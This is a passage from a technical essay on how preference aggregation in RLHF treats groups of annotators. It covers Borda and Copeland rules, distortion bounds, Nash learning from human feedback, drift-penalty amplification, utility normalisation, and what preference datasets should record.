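The right-hand side is the Borda score of $y$. The left-hand side is the average win rate that the reward model predicts for $y$, which depends on $y$ only through its reward $r(y)$. Because $\sigma$ is an increasing function, this win rate rises with the reward, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo found the balancing condition in 1929 while working out how to rate players in a tournament.

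In the running example, the fitted scores are about 2.47 for A, 2.34 for B, 1.86 for C and 0 for D. These scores imply that A beats B 53% of the time, C 65% and D 92%. The true share is 70% in each case, so all three predictions are wrong, but they average 70%, and the fit only has to match that average.

The Borda score favours compromises more than a simple majority vote does. A's score equals M's share of the population, while B's score is two-thirds whatever that share is. If M had 60 members instead of 70, B would win, even though A would still have higher average utility (6.4 to 6.2). Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring broad acceptability over intense support, and mention the classic complaint that it rewards blandness.

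Developers often remove this leniency before training by collecting several answers about each pair and keeping only the majority verdict. The reward then follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many alternatives a response beats by majority vote. Under that rule, A would win even if M had only 51 members.

### The responses that people compare

Suppose the developer adds an exact copy of D to the set. A still wins 70% of its comparisons. B is now compared with two responses that everyone ranks below it, so its Borda score rises to (0.30 + 0.70 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75, and it overtakes A. Each member of N now gets 5 instead of 1, and each member of M gets 7 instead of 10, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

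This matters in practice because a language model usually generates the responses for comparison, and it may produce many paraphrases of one answer and few of another. The developer can merge exact copies, but near-copies are harder to identify. Halpern and colleagues describe a proposal to weight each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. D and its copy would then split the weight that D had alone, and A would win again. The developer still has to decide how to measure the distance between responses, and that technical choice can affect which group does better.

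### Losing the strength of preferences

Suppose 60% of people prefer response $y$ to response $y'$ by 3 points of utility, and the other 40% prefer $y'$ by 8 points. On average, $y'$ is better by 0.4 × 8 − 0.6 × 3 = 1.4 points. Suppose also that each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with their own utilities as the scores. Someone with a 3-point preference picks their favourite 95% of the time, and someone with an 8-point preference does so 99.97% of the time. The predicted share of votes for $y$ is 0.6 × 0.953 + 0.4 × 0.0003, or 57%, so $y$ gets the higher reward.

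The vote still partly reflects how strong preferences are, because people with weak preferences more often pick the response they like less. If all the gaps were a tenth as large, at 0.3 and 0.8 points, $y$ would get 47% of the vote and the better response would win. But once people are nearly certain to pick their favourite, caring more barely changes the vote.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much average utility this can cost. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility that the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that in some populations the method achieves only half of what was possible. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u(y)-u(y')))$, where $\eta$ measures how reliably people choose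 what is better for them. The bounds depend on the quantity

$$k = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}},$$

which is about 1.1 when $\eta = 1$, 2.5 when $\eta = 5$ and 5 when $\eta = 10$. The table assumes unlimited data.

| Method | No limit on drift from the starting model | With a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least $k$ | At least $k$ |
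| Nash learning from human feedback | Exactly $k$ | Exactly $k$ |
| RLHF and DPO | Between roughly $\eta$ (when $\eta$ is large) and $k^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $\eta$, or without limit if the developer picks the two responses in a pair in a correlated way |

The first row means that no processing can fully make up for the missing information. Take $\eta = 5$, and suppose 20% of people value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 80% value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.1. Every comparison is then very close to 50–50. Adjusting the proportions slightly makes the split exact, so the developer cannot tell which response is special, even though its average utility is 0.20 and that of each other response is 0.08.

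RLHF does much worse with a limit on drift because of how it distributes its errors. Suppose $\eta = 10$ and there are three responses. All but three people in 10,000 value the favourite at 1, the passable response at 0.1 and the niche response at 0. Those three value the niche response at 1 and the other two at 0. Suppose also that the favourite appears in comparisons about 22,000 times as often as either of the others, so almost all the data are comparisons with the favourite. The passable response beats the favourite about 27 times in 100,000, and the niche response beats it about 35 times because of the few people who value it. The niche response therefore gets a higher reward than the passable one, although people who compare the two directly prefer the passable one 73% of the time.

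This does no harm if the trained model can produce the favourite. But if the starting model almost never produces it, and the limit on drift prevents training from changing that, only the other two responses are left. The trained model will then produce the niche response, which has an average utility of 0.0003, instead of the other, which has an average of 0.1.

The example depends on a large mismatch between the responses people compare and the responses the starting model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can perform when the two match, which is closer to common practice. Their analysis also considers one prompt at a time and assumes that everyone chooses with the same reliability. The bounds describe the worst population for each method, so they do not predict the utility loss from a typical assistant.

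### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) replaces the single score with a game between two policies. Each policy produces a response, and the policy whose response people are more likely to prefer wins. The developer trains towards an equilibrium of this game, a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time. If a third of people rank three responses $x, y, z$, another third rank them $y, z, x$ and the rest rank them $z, x, y$, then majorities prefer $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. Given this cycle, the equilibrium policy produces each response a third of the time.

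The guarantee on average utility follows from the same property. An NLHF policy wins at least half its comparisons against any permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues show that a policy that wins half the vote has at least $1/k$ of its opponent's average utility. This proof converts votes into utilities once, while their proof for RLHF without a drift limit does so twice, which is why it gives $k^2$ instead of $k$.

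When a majority prefers one response to every alternative, NLHF without a drift penalty produces that response every time instead of dividing its responses between the majority and the minority. Such a response is called a Condorcet winner, and A is one in the running example. Suppose a policy produces B with probability $p$ and A otherwise. Against an opponent that always produces A, it ties when it produces A and wins 30% of the time when it produces B. Counting a tie as half a win, its win rate is $0.5(1-p) + 0.3p = 0.5 - 0.2p$. This is below one half for any $p > 0$, so any policy that sometimes produces B can be beaten. With 51 people in M and 49 in N, the win rate would be $0.5 - 0.01p$, and NLHF would still produce A every time. Adding copies of D does not change this, so they cannot accidentally help N as they did under RLHF.

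A has the highest average utility of the four policies, 7.3, so choosing it gives a distortion of 1, the best possible. Distortion therefore would not reveal a problem, but within N alone, the best policy gives 5.5 and A gives 1, a ratio of 5.5.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that NLHF's guarantee covers the population as a whole but not its subgroups. They tested this with people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person for training and measuring utility with held-out ratings. For the worst-served group, the best single choice or mixture of coffees was 1.28 times as good as what NLHF delivered. A method that could serve different coffees to different groups reduced this figure to 1.08. That method requires information about which groups each user belongs to, so it cannot help a developer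 who must give everyone the same policy.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

A reward model that can set each response's score separately will score B above D whenever everyone prefers B to D. Anyone who prefers D to some third response also prefers B to it, so B has the higher Borda score. Real reward models compute scores from features of the text using shared parameters. This lets them score responses that nobody has compared, but it also means they cannot set each score separately.

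*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that this sharing can make the model rank a response below one that everyone considers worse. The theorem covers linear rewards, which are weighted sums of fixed features, and a broad class of loss functions that includes the logistic loss.

A version of their example uses two features, detail and politeness. Two-thirds of people like both equally, and the other third dislike detail and don't care about politeness.

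| Response | Detail | Politeness | Utility for two-thirds | Utility for one-third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| $b$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| $c$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $c'$ | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Two-thirds of people rank the options other than $c'$ in the order $a, b, c$, and one-third rank them in reverse. The Bradley–Terry fit puts equal gaps between these three scores, since the comparisons record only the order. The reward has to be about 0.47 times detail, with no weight on politeness, to produce equal gaps. Everyone prefers $c'$ to $c$, but $c'$ has slightly less detail, so it gets a lower reward.

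Telling the developer about this unanimous preference does not fix the problem. Suppose the training data include $c'$, near-copies of $a$ and $b$, and every comparison among the six responses. Because $c$ and $c'$ are so similar, getting their order wrong adds almost nothing to the loss. Changing the weights enough to correct the order would worsen the fit on the many comparisons between responses that are far apart.

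Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, describe how disagreement between people limits the weights of a fitted reward. Conflicting answers penalise large score gaps in either direction, so the fit cannot simply increase all its weights until it ranks every unanimous comparison correctly. Common comparisons, and comparisons between very different responses, have the most influence on the weights. More flexible rewards can also get unanimous comparisons wrong, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with bounded parameters.

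Several methods can keep a linear reward from violating unanimous preferences. Ge and colleagues construct a rule, based on Copeland's, that considers only rankings consistent with every unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) imposes the unanimous comparisons as constraints in a linear program. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the ordinary loss and change the data. They show that, under suitable assumptions, a linear reward respects unanimity if the differences between compared responses have equal length and are spread evenly across all directions. Real datasets are unlikely to meet that condition, but the result suggests that developers could reduce the problem by choosing comparisons more carefully.

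These results are all theoretical. They show that a reversal can happen but not how often, and large groups of annotators rarely agree unanimously. Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem is more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A response could then receive a higher reward than another despite being less helpful and more harmful. In the running example, even the developer's choice of B over D is not guaranteed.

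### How the drift penalty amplifies majorities

Everything so far concerns which response gets the highest reward. A weak drift penalty then magnifies the majority's lead, as it did earlier with 70 annotators against 30. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show that if a share $p$ of people prefer the first of two responses, the trained policy produces it with probability proportional to

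$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ and a neutral starting model, the policy behaves as if it picked an annotator at random and followed that person's preference. But Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the odds of choosing one response over another to a power between 10 and 100.

With more than two responses, the penalty amplifies the gaps between fitted scores, which can be smaller than the gaps implied by the votes. The reward model predicts that A beats B 53% of the time instead of 70%, so the gap between their scores is only about 0.12. If the policy started from equal probabilities, it would produce A about three and a half times as often as B at $\beta = 0.1$. At $\beta = 0.01$, the odds would be more than 200,000 to 1, and members of N would almost never see B.

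The same penalty keeps the model close to its starting point and keeps its responses varied, so weakening it to let training change the model more also reduces variety. Slocum and colleagues weight the two effects separately, with $\beta$ for closeness and $\alpha$ for variety, which makes the policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,p^{1/\alpha}$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ stops the amplification however small $\beta$ is.

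The researchers tried this on a seven-billion-parameter language model from Mistral and found that an intermediate setting of $\alpha$ worked best. Moving $\alpha$ all the way to 1 made the text worse, and they suspect noise in the data. Raters in the dataset disagree 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement may be error, which amplifying the majority helps to remove.

### Whose preferences the reward model predicts

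A reward model can also fail a group by predicting its preferences badly. In the running example, the ranking A, B, C, D correctly predicts all six of M's pairwise preferences but only two of N's six. No other ranking predicts more of the users' answers overall. The gap in accuracy therefore comes from conflict between the groups, so better training on the same objective would not close it.

Chakraborty and colleagues, who proposed MaxMin-RLHF, proved a lower bound on how far a single reward must fall short for some group when groups' preferences differ. Experiments that measure the size of this gap are still small. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of 60 raters who made 971 comparisons across 20 prompts. One group of 20 raters preferred concise answers, another detailed ones and the third technical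 ones. The researchers trained one reward model on all the comparisons, then automatically sorted the raters into three clusters and trained a separate reward model for each.

| | One reward model | Separate reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| Best-predicted group | 56.2% | 73.1% |
| Worst-predicted group | 40.3% | 63.5% |
| Gap between them | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

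Gopinadh and colleagues conclude that averaging lets the majority dominate. Their design can't support this, because the three groups were the same size and the "majority" was the group that the single model predicted best. That model also did worse than a coin flip overall, which makes it a weak baseline. The test set came from a quarter of the raters, so each group's accuracy is based on roughly 80 comparisons and could easily be off by 10 points either way. The rise in overall accuracy is too large to be due to chance, but the narrowing of the gap could be. The researchers used a simple logistic regression as the reward model and did not train a policy on it, so the experiment doesn't show what any group would have received.

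In *From Efficiency to Equity*, Gowaikar, Mushkani and colleagues (2024) used real people's ratings to calculate how badly a model predicts each individual, rather than each group. They then applied measures that economists use for income inequality. The Gini coefficient is the average difference between two people's errors, divided by twice the mean error, so 0 means the model predicts everyone equally well. The Kuznets ratio, as they use it, compares the fifth of people with the largest errors to the fifth with the smallest.

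One of the researchers' datasets contained ratings of 100 jokes. From the people who had rated every joke, they selected 1,000 whose tastes differed as much as possible, which probably makes the inequality larger than it would be in an ordinary group. They trained a model to predict a single score for each joke that applied to everyone. With standard methods of putting people's ratings on a common scale, the Gini coefficient was 0.14, and errors for the worst-predicted fifth of people were nearly five times as large as those for the best-predicted fifth. As training went on, the average error fell and inequality rose.

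Another scaling method, designed to preserve preferences that everyone shares, reduced the Gini coefficient to 0.10 and the Kuznets ratio to 2.8. But the average error more than tripled, and the largest gap between any two people nearly tripled. This looks like levelling down, although the method also changes the scale of the ratings, so the errors may not be strictly comparable.

The other dataset contained 19,990 comparisons of Montreal street scenes by 22 people chosen for their diversity. Accuracy was only about 50 to 52%, and inequality tended to be higher on the criteria the model predicted best. The cause is uncertain because people who gave cautious ratings near zero were easier to predict, and some people rated more images than others.

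Gowaikar and colleagues also used the Atkinson index, which can put extra weight on one end of a distribution. For incomes, its most extreme version depends on the poorest person. They applied the same formula to the joke model's errors, where the lowest error belongs to the person the model predicts best. A high index then mostly means that the model predicts somebody very well, and is weak evidence about the person it serves worst.

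Developers could run similar checks on their own data if they kept a record of who gave each answer. Gowaikar and colleagues found that several widely used preference datasets don't include this information. Even with it, accurate predictions would only show a developer what each group prefers. If the developer had a perfect reward model for M and another for N but could train only one policy, someone would still have to choose between A, B and C.

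## What comparisons reveal about the size of each person's gain

To choose between A, B and C, the developer has to compare what members of M would lose with what members of N would gain. This is easy in the running example, where a 5 means the same thing for everyone by assumption. Real annotators pick one response over another instead of supplying such numbers, and their choices reveal less about the size of a gain than a fitted reward model's scores might suggest.

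### Levels, differences and scale

"A member of N is worse off under A than a member of M" compares levels of utility. "A member of N gains more from switching to B than a member of M loses" compares differences. A developer could know that N's gain is larger than M's loss without knowing which group is better off under A. But the developer can compare one person's gain with another's loss only if both people's utilities are measured in the same unit, or scale.

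Distributive rules need different parts of this information. Maximin, which ranks policies by the utility of the worst-off person, requires comparing people's utility levels. Adding up utilities requires differences in a common unit but not levels. Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities, requires a meaningful zero for each person but no common unit, because doubling one person's utilities doubles the product for every policy and leaves the ranking unchanged. The table shows which policy each rule selects when N's numbers change and M's stay the same.

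| Rule | Original numbers | 10 added to N's utilities | N's utilities doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over all 100 users | A | A | B |
| Maximin | C | A | B |
| Nash welfare | B | A | B |

After the developer adds 10, members of N have at least 11 under every policy, more than members of M get under any policy. M is then the worst-off group, so maximin selects A, the best policy for M. Doubling N's utilities doubles its total gain from switching to B, from 120 to 240. M's total loss is still 210, so B now has the higher sum.

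### What one person's choices can fix

Suppose person $i$ chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with a personal level of consistency $\eta_i$:

$$P_i(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(\eta_i\,[u_i(y) - u_i(y')]\big).$$

Adding 10 to all of this person's utilities does not change any prediction, just as with the scores of a reward model. Neither does doubling the utilities and halving $\eta_i$. The developer learns only the differences in utility multiplied by $\eta_i$, no matter how many comparisons the person makes. *Optimal Top-$k$ Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) treats utilities as fixed only up to an additive constant.

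Offering more options at once does not reveal the constant. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) points out that adding the same amount to all of a person's utilities never changes which option they choose, even if the amount varies randomly from person to person. Measuring the strength of preferences does not reveal it either. *ResponseRank* (2025) ranks comparisons by that strength and still recovers utilities only up to an added constant. It adds that if people compare poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with code, the data give no basis for comparing the utility of a poem with that of a program. The developer therefore cannot tell whether a person is better served on one kind of prompt than on another.

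The unknown scale can bias a sum of people's gains. Suppose two people would gain equally from getting B instead of A. One reads carefully and picks B 95% of the time, while the other is tired and picks it 73% of the time. The fitted gaps are about 2.9 and 1.0, so the careful reader appears to gain about three times as much. In the running example, B beats A if a point for N counts just 1.75 times as much as a point for M, so an error of this size could decide the outcome.

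The careful reader might also care more, and the choices alone do not show which explanation is right. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does not treat a fitted scale as a measure of annotators' noise, and finds that variation in response length can affect the scale even when the strength of preference is unchanged. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), a dataset of clinicians' judgements about mental healthcare, gives each annotator a slope and an offset but confines the slopes to between 0.5 and 2. The limits reflect a judgement about how much of the variation between clinicians to remove.

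The scale of the population's average is harmless by comparison, because doubling every score has the same effect on the trained policy as halving the drift penalty $\beta$. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows that, when utilities are linear in a response's features, varying the penalty produces the same set of policies for any two reward functions that differ only in scale. It also says that widely accepted axioms justify adding up utilities. But axioms such as Harsanyi's don't determine each person's weight, and rescaling one person's utilities amounts to changing that weight.

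Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the constant that comparisons leave undetermined to argue against some distributive rules. They consider rules that score a response using only people's utilities for that response, and they require the ranking of responses to be the same for all utilities consistent with the comparisons. Under weak conditions, only weighted sums meet this requirement, so it rules out maximin and Nash welfare. They choose the plain average because any other weights would count people unequally.

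The proof does not cover rules that score a response by its gain over another response, because the unknown constant cancels. Maximin applied to people's gains over a baseline is therefore well defined, provided the developer can defend the baseline.

### Choosing a zero and a unit

A normalisation is a convention that fixes the zero of each person's utility, and sometimes the unit. The table applies five normalisations to the running example, still summing over all 100 users.

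| Normalisation | What it treats as equal for everyone | Sum selects | Maximin selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over policy D | Utility under D | A | C |
| Gain over policy A | Utility under A | A | A |
| Loss compared with one's best policy | Utility under one's best policy | A | B |
| Worst policy 0, best policy 1 | Utility at both ends of one's range | A | B |
| Random choice of policy 0, best policy 1 | Utility under a random choice and under one's best policy | B | B |

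The usual reference policy is the starting model. If that model behaves like D, maximin selects C, which gives everyone a gain of 1.5. If it behaves like A, maximin keeps A, because every alternative leaves M worse off than the baseline. Maximin likewise keeps any Pareto-efficient baseline, since moving away from it makes somebody's gain negative. Measuring gains from the starting model assumes that it serves everyone equally well, which is doubtful if its training data came mostly from one group.

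*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) measures each group's loss relative to the policy that would be best for that group. Adding 10 to N's utilities doesn't change this loss. Using this measure assumes that everyone has an equal claim to their favourite policy, however much satisfying their tastes burdens others. The measure also sets only the zero point of each group's utility scale, so the developer still needs a common unit to compare M's loss with N's.

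Rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 creates a common unit by assuming that the gap between best and worst matters equally to everyone. Someone who barely notices the difference between policies then counts as much as someone whose work depends on it. The result also depends on which policies are listed. If the developer adds a policy that refuses every request, which gives everyone a utility of 0, it becomes the worst policy for both groups, even though nobody would choose it. The average is then 0.755 for A and 0.763 for B, so B now has the higher sum instead of A.

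The last row of the table uses the formula

$$\frac{V(\pi) - V(\pi_{\text{random}})}{V(\pi_{\text{best}}) - V(\pi_{\text{random}})},$$

where $V$ is a policy's expected utility. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) uses a formula of this kind to judge how close a policy comes to the best possible, counting anything above 0.9 as near-optimal. It works well for that purpose because only one reward function is involved. Used to compare people, it gives extra weight to anyone whose favourite is only slightly better than a random choice. For N that gap is 1.6 points and for M it is 3.4, so a point for N counts about twice as much.

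### Robbins's doubt and Harsanyi's answer

The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could establish that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. In a 1938 note he retold a story in which a British official in India explained Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism to a Brahmin, who replied that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he could think of no scientific test that would prove the claim wrong. He was willing to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, but he regarded this as an ethical assumption rather than a fact.

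In the running example, a factor of ten in N's favour would be more than enough to move the sum from A to C.

In the 1955 article that contains his theorem, Harsanyi replied that people compare satisfactions all the time by imagining themselves in someone else's place, with that person's tastes and upbringing. They often get it wrong, he said, but better knowledge of psychology would correct many of their mistakes. If two people are alike in every observable respect, Harsanyi saw no reason to suppose that one feels ten times as much satisfaction as the other.

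The disagreement is partly about whether refusing to assume hidden differences between people counts as evidence or is itself a convention. Harsanyi seems right that anyone who claims a hidden difference should give a reason for it. But his method requires knowing a good deal about the people involved, and a preference dataset may record nothing about an annotator except which of two responses they picked. A developer who accepts his answer in principle may therefore lack the information to apply it.

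### One comparison per person

Even after the developer has chosen a common unit and zero, the data may not show how unequal people's utilities are. Suppose one response gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half the population a 3 and the other half a 1. Halpern and colleagues use this case to show that two responses with the same average utility can differ in Nash welfare, which is higher when everyone gets a 2. If each person compares the two responses once, the vote splits evenly, as it would if both responses gave everyone a 2.

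Chidambaram and colleagues show that a larger variety of questions does not help. Suppose a person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, such as detail and politeness. Half the population has one set of weights, and the other half has the same weights with the signs reversed. If the first half prefers one response by $t$ points, the other half prefers the alternative by $t$, and the share of votes for the first response is

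$$\tfrac12\sigma(t) + \tfrac12\sigma(-t) = \tfrac12.$$

Voters split evenly on every pair of responses, however strong their preferences are. The data would be the same if nobody cared about any of the features.

Single comparisons also don't show whether the same people lose every time. If 100 annotators split 70 to 30 on each of ten prompts, the same 30 people might be in the minority every time, or the minorities might be spread so that everyone loses three times. A developer who asks each annotator about only one prompt can't distinguish the two cases. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for the probit model, in which people's utilities follow a bell-shaped distribution. They show that with three or more options, infinitely many patterns of correlation between utilities fit the same pairwise data.

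### The average and the spread

In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) determine exactly how much a developer can learn from very few answers per person. They represent each response by a feature vector $\phi$ and each person by a weight vector $\theta$ of length one. A person's utility from a response is $\theta\cdot\phi$, and people always pick the response with higher utility. The developer can ask about pairs that differ in any direction $q$ in feature space, and can sample as many people as needed.

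One comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. For one person, the directions that get a "yes" fill the half of the sphere centred on $\theta$. If every direction that gets a "no" counts as zero, averaging over the whole sphere gives a vector that points along $\theta$, with a length $c_d$ that depends only on the number of features $d$. Averaging over the population then gives

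$$\mathbb{E}[\theta] = \frac{1}{c_d}\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[Q_1(q)\,q\big],$$

where $Q_1(q)$ is the share of people who say yes to direction $q$. If 70% of people care only about detail and 30% only about politeness, the average weights are (0.7, 0.3). A response with 2 units of detail and 1 of politeness therefore has an average utility of 1.7. With two features $c_d$ is about 0.32, but with a thousand it is about 0.013, so the signal is much fainter and the developer needs more people.

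The developer cannot learn from the same data how widely gains vary between people. Suppose half of one population wants detailed answers and the other half wants brief ones. In a second population, everyone is indifferent to detail, but half want polite answers and half want blunt ones. Every comparison splits evenly in both populations, so the developer cannot tell whether a detailed answer or a polite one would divide people.

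This rules out any objective that depends on the variance of utility, because the best choice under such an objective could differ between two populations that look identical in the data. Ge and colleagues' example is average utility minus $\alpha$ times the standard deviation. In the running example, that objective selects A when $\alpha$ is below about 0.28, B up to about 0.98, and C above that.

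Asking each person two questions solves the problem. Suppose both pairs differ mainly in detail, with small and unrelated differences in politeness. People who are divided over detail will pick the more detailed response both times or neither time. People who are divided over politeness will be consistent about detail only half the time. In general,

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta\theta^{\top}] = \frac{1}{c_d^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{q,q'}\big[Q_2(q,q')\,q\,q'^{\top}\big],$$

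where $Q_2$ is the share of people who say yes to both questions. This matrix, together with the average weights, gives the variance of utility for any response.

Asking each person two questions is enough to reveal the whole distribution of preferences. In data from single comparisons, two people with exactly opposite preferences cancel out. They also cancel in averages of odd powers of the weights, but not in averages of even powers, such as the variance. Single comparisons therefore reveal all the odd averages, but nothing about the even ones beyond what the odd ones imply. Pairs of answers from the same person reveal the even averages too, because an even power is a product of two odd powers and the pairs reveal the average of such products. Estimating the finer details of the distribution this way takes more people than estimating the variance.

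One graded comparison can replace the two ordinary ones. The developer asks whether the person prefers one response to another by more than some threshold, and for almost any threshold can learn the whole distribution from the answers. In a population divided over detail, half the people would report a strong preference for the more detailed of two otherwise similar responses, while nobody in the population divided over politeness would. Many datasets already record whether a preference is strong or weak. The method assumes that "strong" means the same thing to everyone and that the developer can control how far apart the two responses are.

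### Annotator identifiers and repeated questions

The two-question method works only if the developer knows that both answers came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues prove that when people choose with some randomness and the developer has no information about annotators, no M-estimator can reliably recover the variance across people of the utility gap between two responses, even with unlimited data. M-estimators choose parameters by minimising an average loss, and include most practical training methods.

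They address this by linking pairs of answers from the same annotator. Take the two populations from the start, in which 70% of answers favour the first response. If everyone picks it 70% of the time, a person asked twice will pick it both times in 49% of cases. If 70 people always pick it and 30 never do, that happens in 70% of cases. Subtracting the square of the overall share, 0.49, gives the variance in people's probabilities of choosing the first response, which is 0 in the first population and 0.21 in the second. Dividing this variance by the squared slope of the logistic curve gives an approximate variance in the utility gap.

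Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, add that an even vote can also come from people who see no difference and guess because they have to choose. Repeated questions measure lasting disagreement between people, an option to abstain or declare a tie measures indifference, and neither can replace the other. They tested this only on synthetic data, with at most 64 repeated pairs per question alongside 512 ordinary answers. Real annotators might remember their first answers and so seem more consistent than they are. Asking different questions, as Ge and colleagues do, reduces this problem but relies more heavily on their model of utility.

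If every type of user labels every pair, the developer can recover the average utility from noisy choices. Suppose three types are equally common. Two prefer $y$ by 1.5 points each, and the third prefers $y'$ by 4, so $y'$ has the higher average. In anonymous data, $y$ wins 55% of the vote. But all three types pick $y'$ together in 3.3% of cases and $y$ together in only 1.2%. The ratio of these two rates is $e^{4-1.5-1.5} = e$, so the developer can get the sum of the utility gaps by taking its logarithm.

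That method throws away 95% of the data in this example. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and finds the best average has to ignore every case of disagreement. They tested the method on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with three simulated types who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Agreement with the true average rose from 67.4% to 71.7% for the trained policy and from 89.6% to 93.9% for a reward model. To get enough unanimous cases, they redrew the simulated answers until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with real people. As a more practical alternative, they suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores.

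### Choosing among three responses

Chidambaram and colleagues propose asking people to pick the best of three responses instead of the better of two. If half the population gains 3 points for each step up from a short to a medium to a long answer, and the other half loses 3, every pairwise vote splits evenly, as it would if nobody cared about length. But when people choose from all three, they pick the medium answer only about 5% of the time, compared with 33% if nobody cared.

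Under mild conditions, one such choice from each of many people identifies the full distribution of weights. The responses must vary enough, utility must be linear in their features, and people must choose by the Bradley–Terry formula extended to three options. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the probit model. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, use "ternary" differently, for comparisons of two responses that allow a tie.

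The strongest argument for three-way choices is that they work with anonymous data. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that binary comparisons are insufficient even when each person makes several, but their proof covers only one comparison per person. Linking each person's answers would reveal the division in their example. If half the population prefers the first response by 3 points and the other half prefers the second by 3 points, a person asked twice picks the first both times in 45% of cases, compared with 25% if everyone were indifferent. A developer who can keep identifiers therefore has less need for three-way choices.

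### Why the results on average welfare seem to conflict

Ge and colleagues find that one comparison per person identifies average welfare. Halpern and colleagues state that comparisons cannot reliably identify the response with the highest average utility unless the link function is linear. The link function turns a difference in utility into the probability of choosing one response over another. Neither the logistic curve nor the rule of always picking the better response is linear. Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous data cannot reveal the ranking by average utility. These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions.

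| | Average identified | Average not identified |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of preferences | Everyone's weights have length one | Can vary freely between people |
| Utility | Weighted sum of known features | Any number for each response |
| Pairs compared | Every direction in the space of features | A given set, possibly a single pair |

Suppose 60% of people prefer the more detailed of two responses and 40% prefer the briefer one. This vote alone doesn't show which group cares more. In the model used by Ge and colleagues, a developer can find out from other questions that show how much politeness each person would give up for brevity. Someone who would give up a lot must put most of their weight on brevity. The developer can compare that weight with other people's because everyone's weights have the same total length.

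The conflict arises when some people have stronger preferences overall, not from random errors in their answers. If everyone's preferences are equally strong and everyone errs according to the same formula, the average over all directions still points along each person's weights, with the same length for everyone. When strength differs, a non-linear link gives too little weight to the people who care most. With error-free choices, multiplying one person's weights by ten changes none of their answers. Setting the length of everyone's weights to one removes these differences by assumption, and the data then identify an average of the normalised utilities.

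The result on three-way choices allows people's weights to have any length but assumes that everyone's choices contain the same amount of noise. A developer must therefore assume either that people care equally overall or that they are equally careful. Neither is likely to be exactly true, and the developer cannot tell from the data described so far which is closer to the truth.

Ge and colleagues also assume where zero utility lies. They write utility as $\theta\cdot\phi$, which gives everyone a utility of 0 for a response whose features are all zero. Adding a different constant to each person's utility would change the variance across people without changing anyone's answers. Shirali and colleagues estimate the variance of the difference in utility between two responses, which avoids this problem because the constants cancel. This variance measures how unequally people gain from switching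 between the two responses.

### What a dataset must record

Ge and colleagues note that preference datasets typically lack annotator identifiers, so a developer who wants to apply a distributive rule needs to collect more data.

| What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| A code linking answers by the same annotator, with at least two answers each | Measuring how unequally people gain, and whether the same people keep losing |
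| The same question asked twice, for a sample of annotators | Separating lasting disagreement from carelessness |
| An option to declare a tie or abstain | Separating indifference from a real division |
| A strength grade, or the best of three responses | Learning about the spread from people who answer only once |
| Comparisons with a common baseline response on each prompt | Measuring everyone's gains from the same starting point |

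The code need not reveal anyone's name. It lets the developer find groups of people with similar preferences, but a rule that protects a particular group, such as elderly users, also requires knowing who belongs to it. Halpern and colleagues mention that the time people take to answer can give information about how strong their preferences are, and software can record it without asking extra questions. Slow readers would need a separate adjustment, which also requires knowing which answers are theirs.

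The developer should also record the zero point and the unit used to compare people. With the same answers from the same 100 users, maximin selects C if gains are measured from D, but A if they are measured from A.

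## Rules for weighing gains and losses

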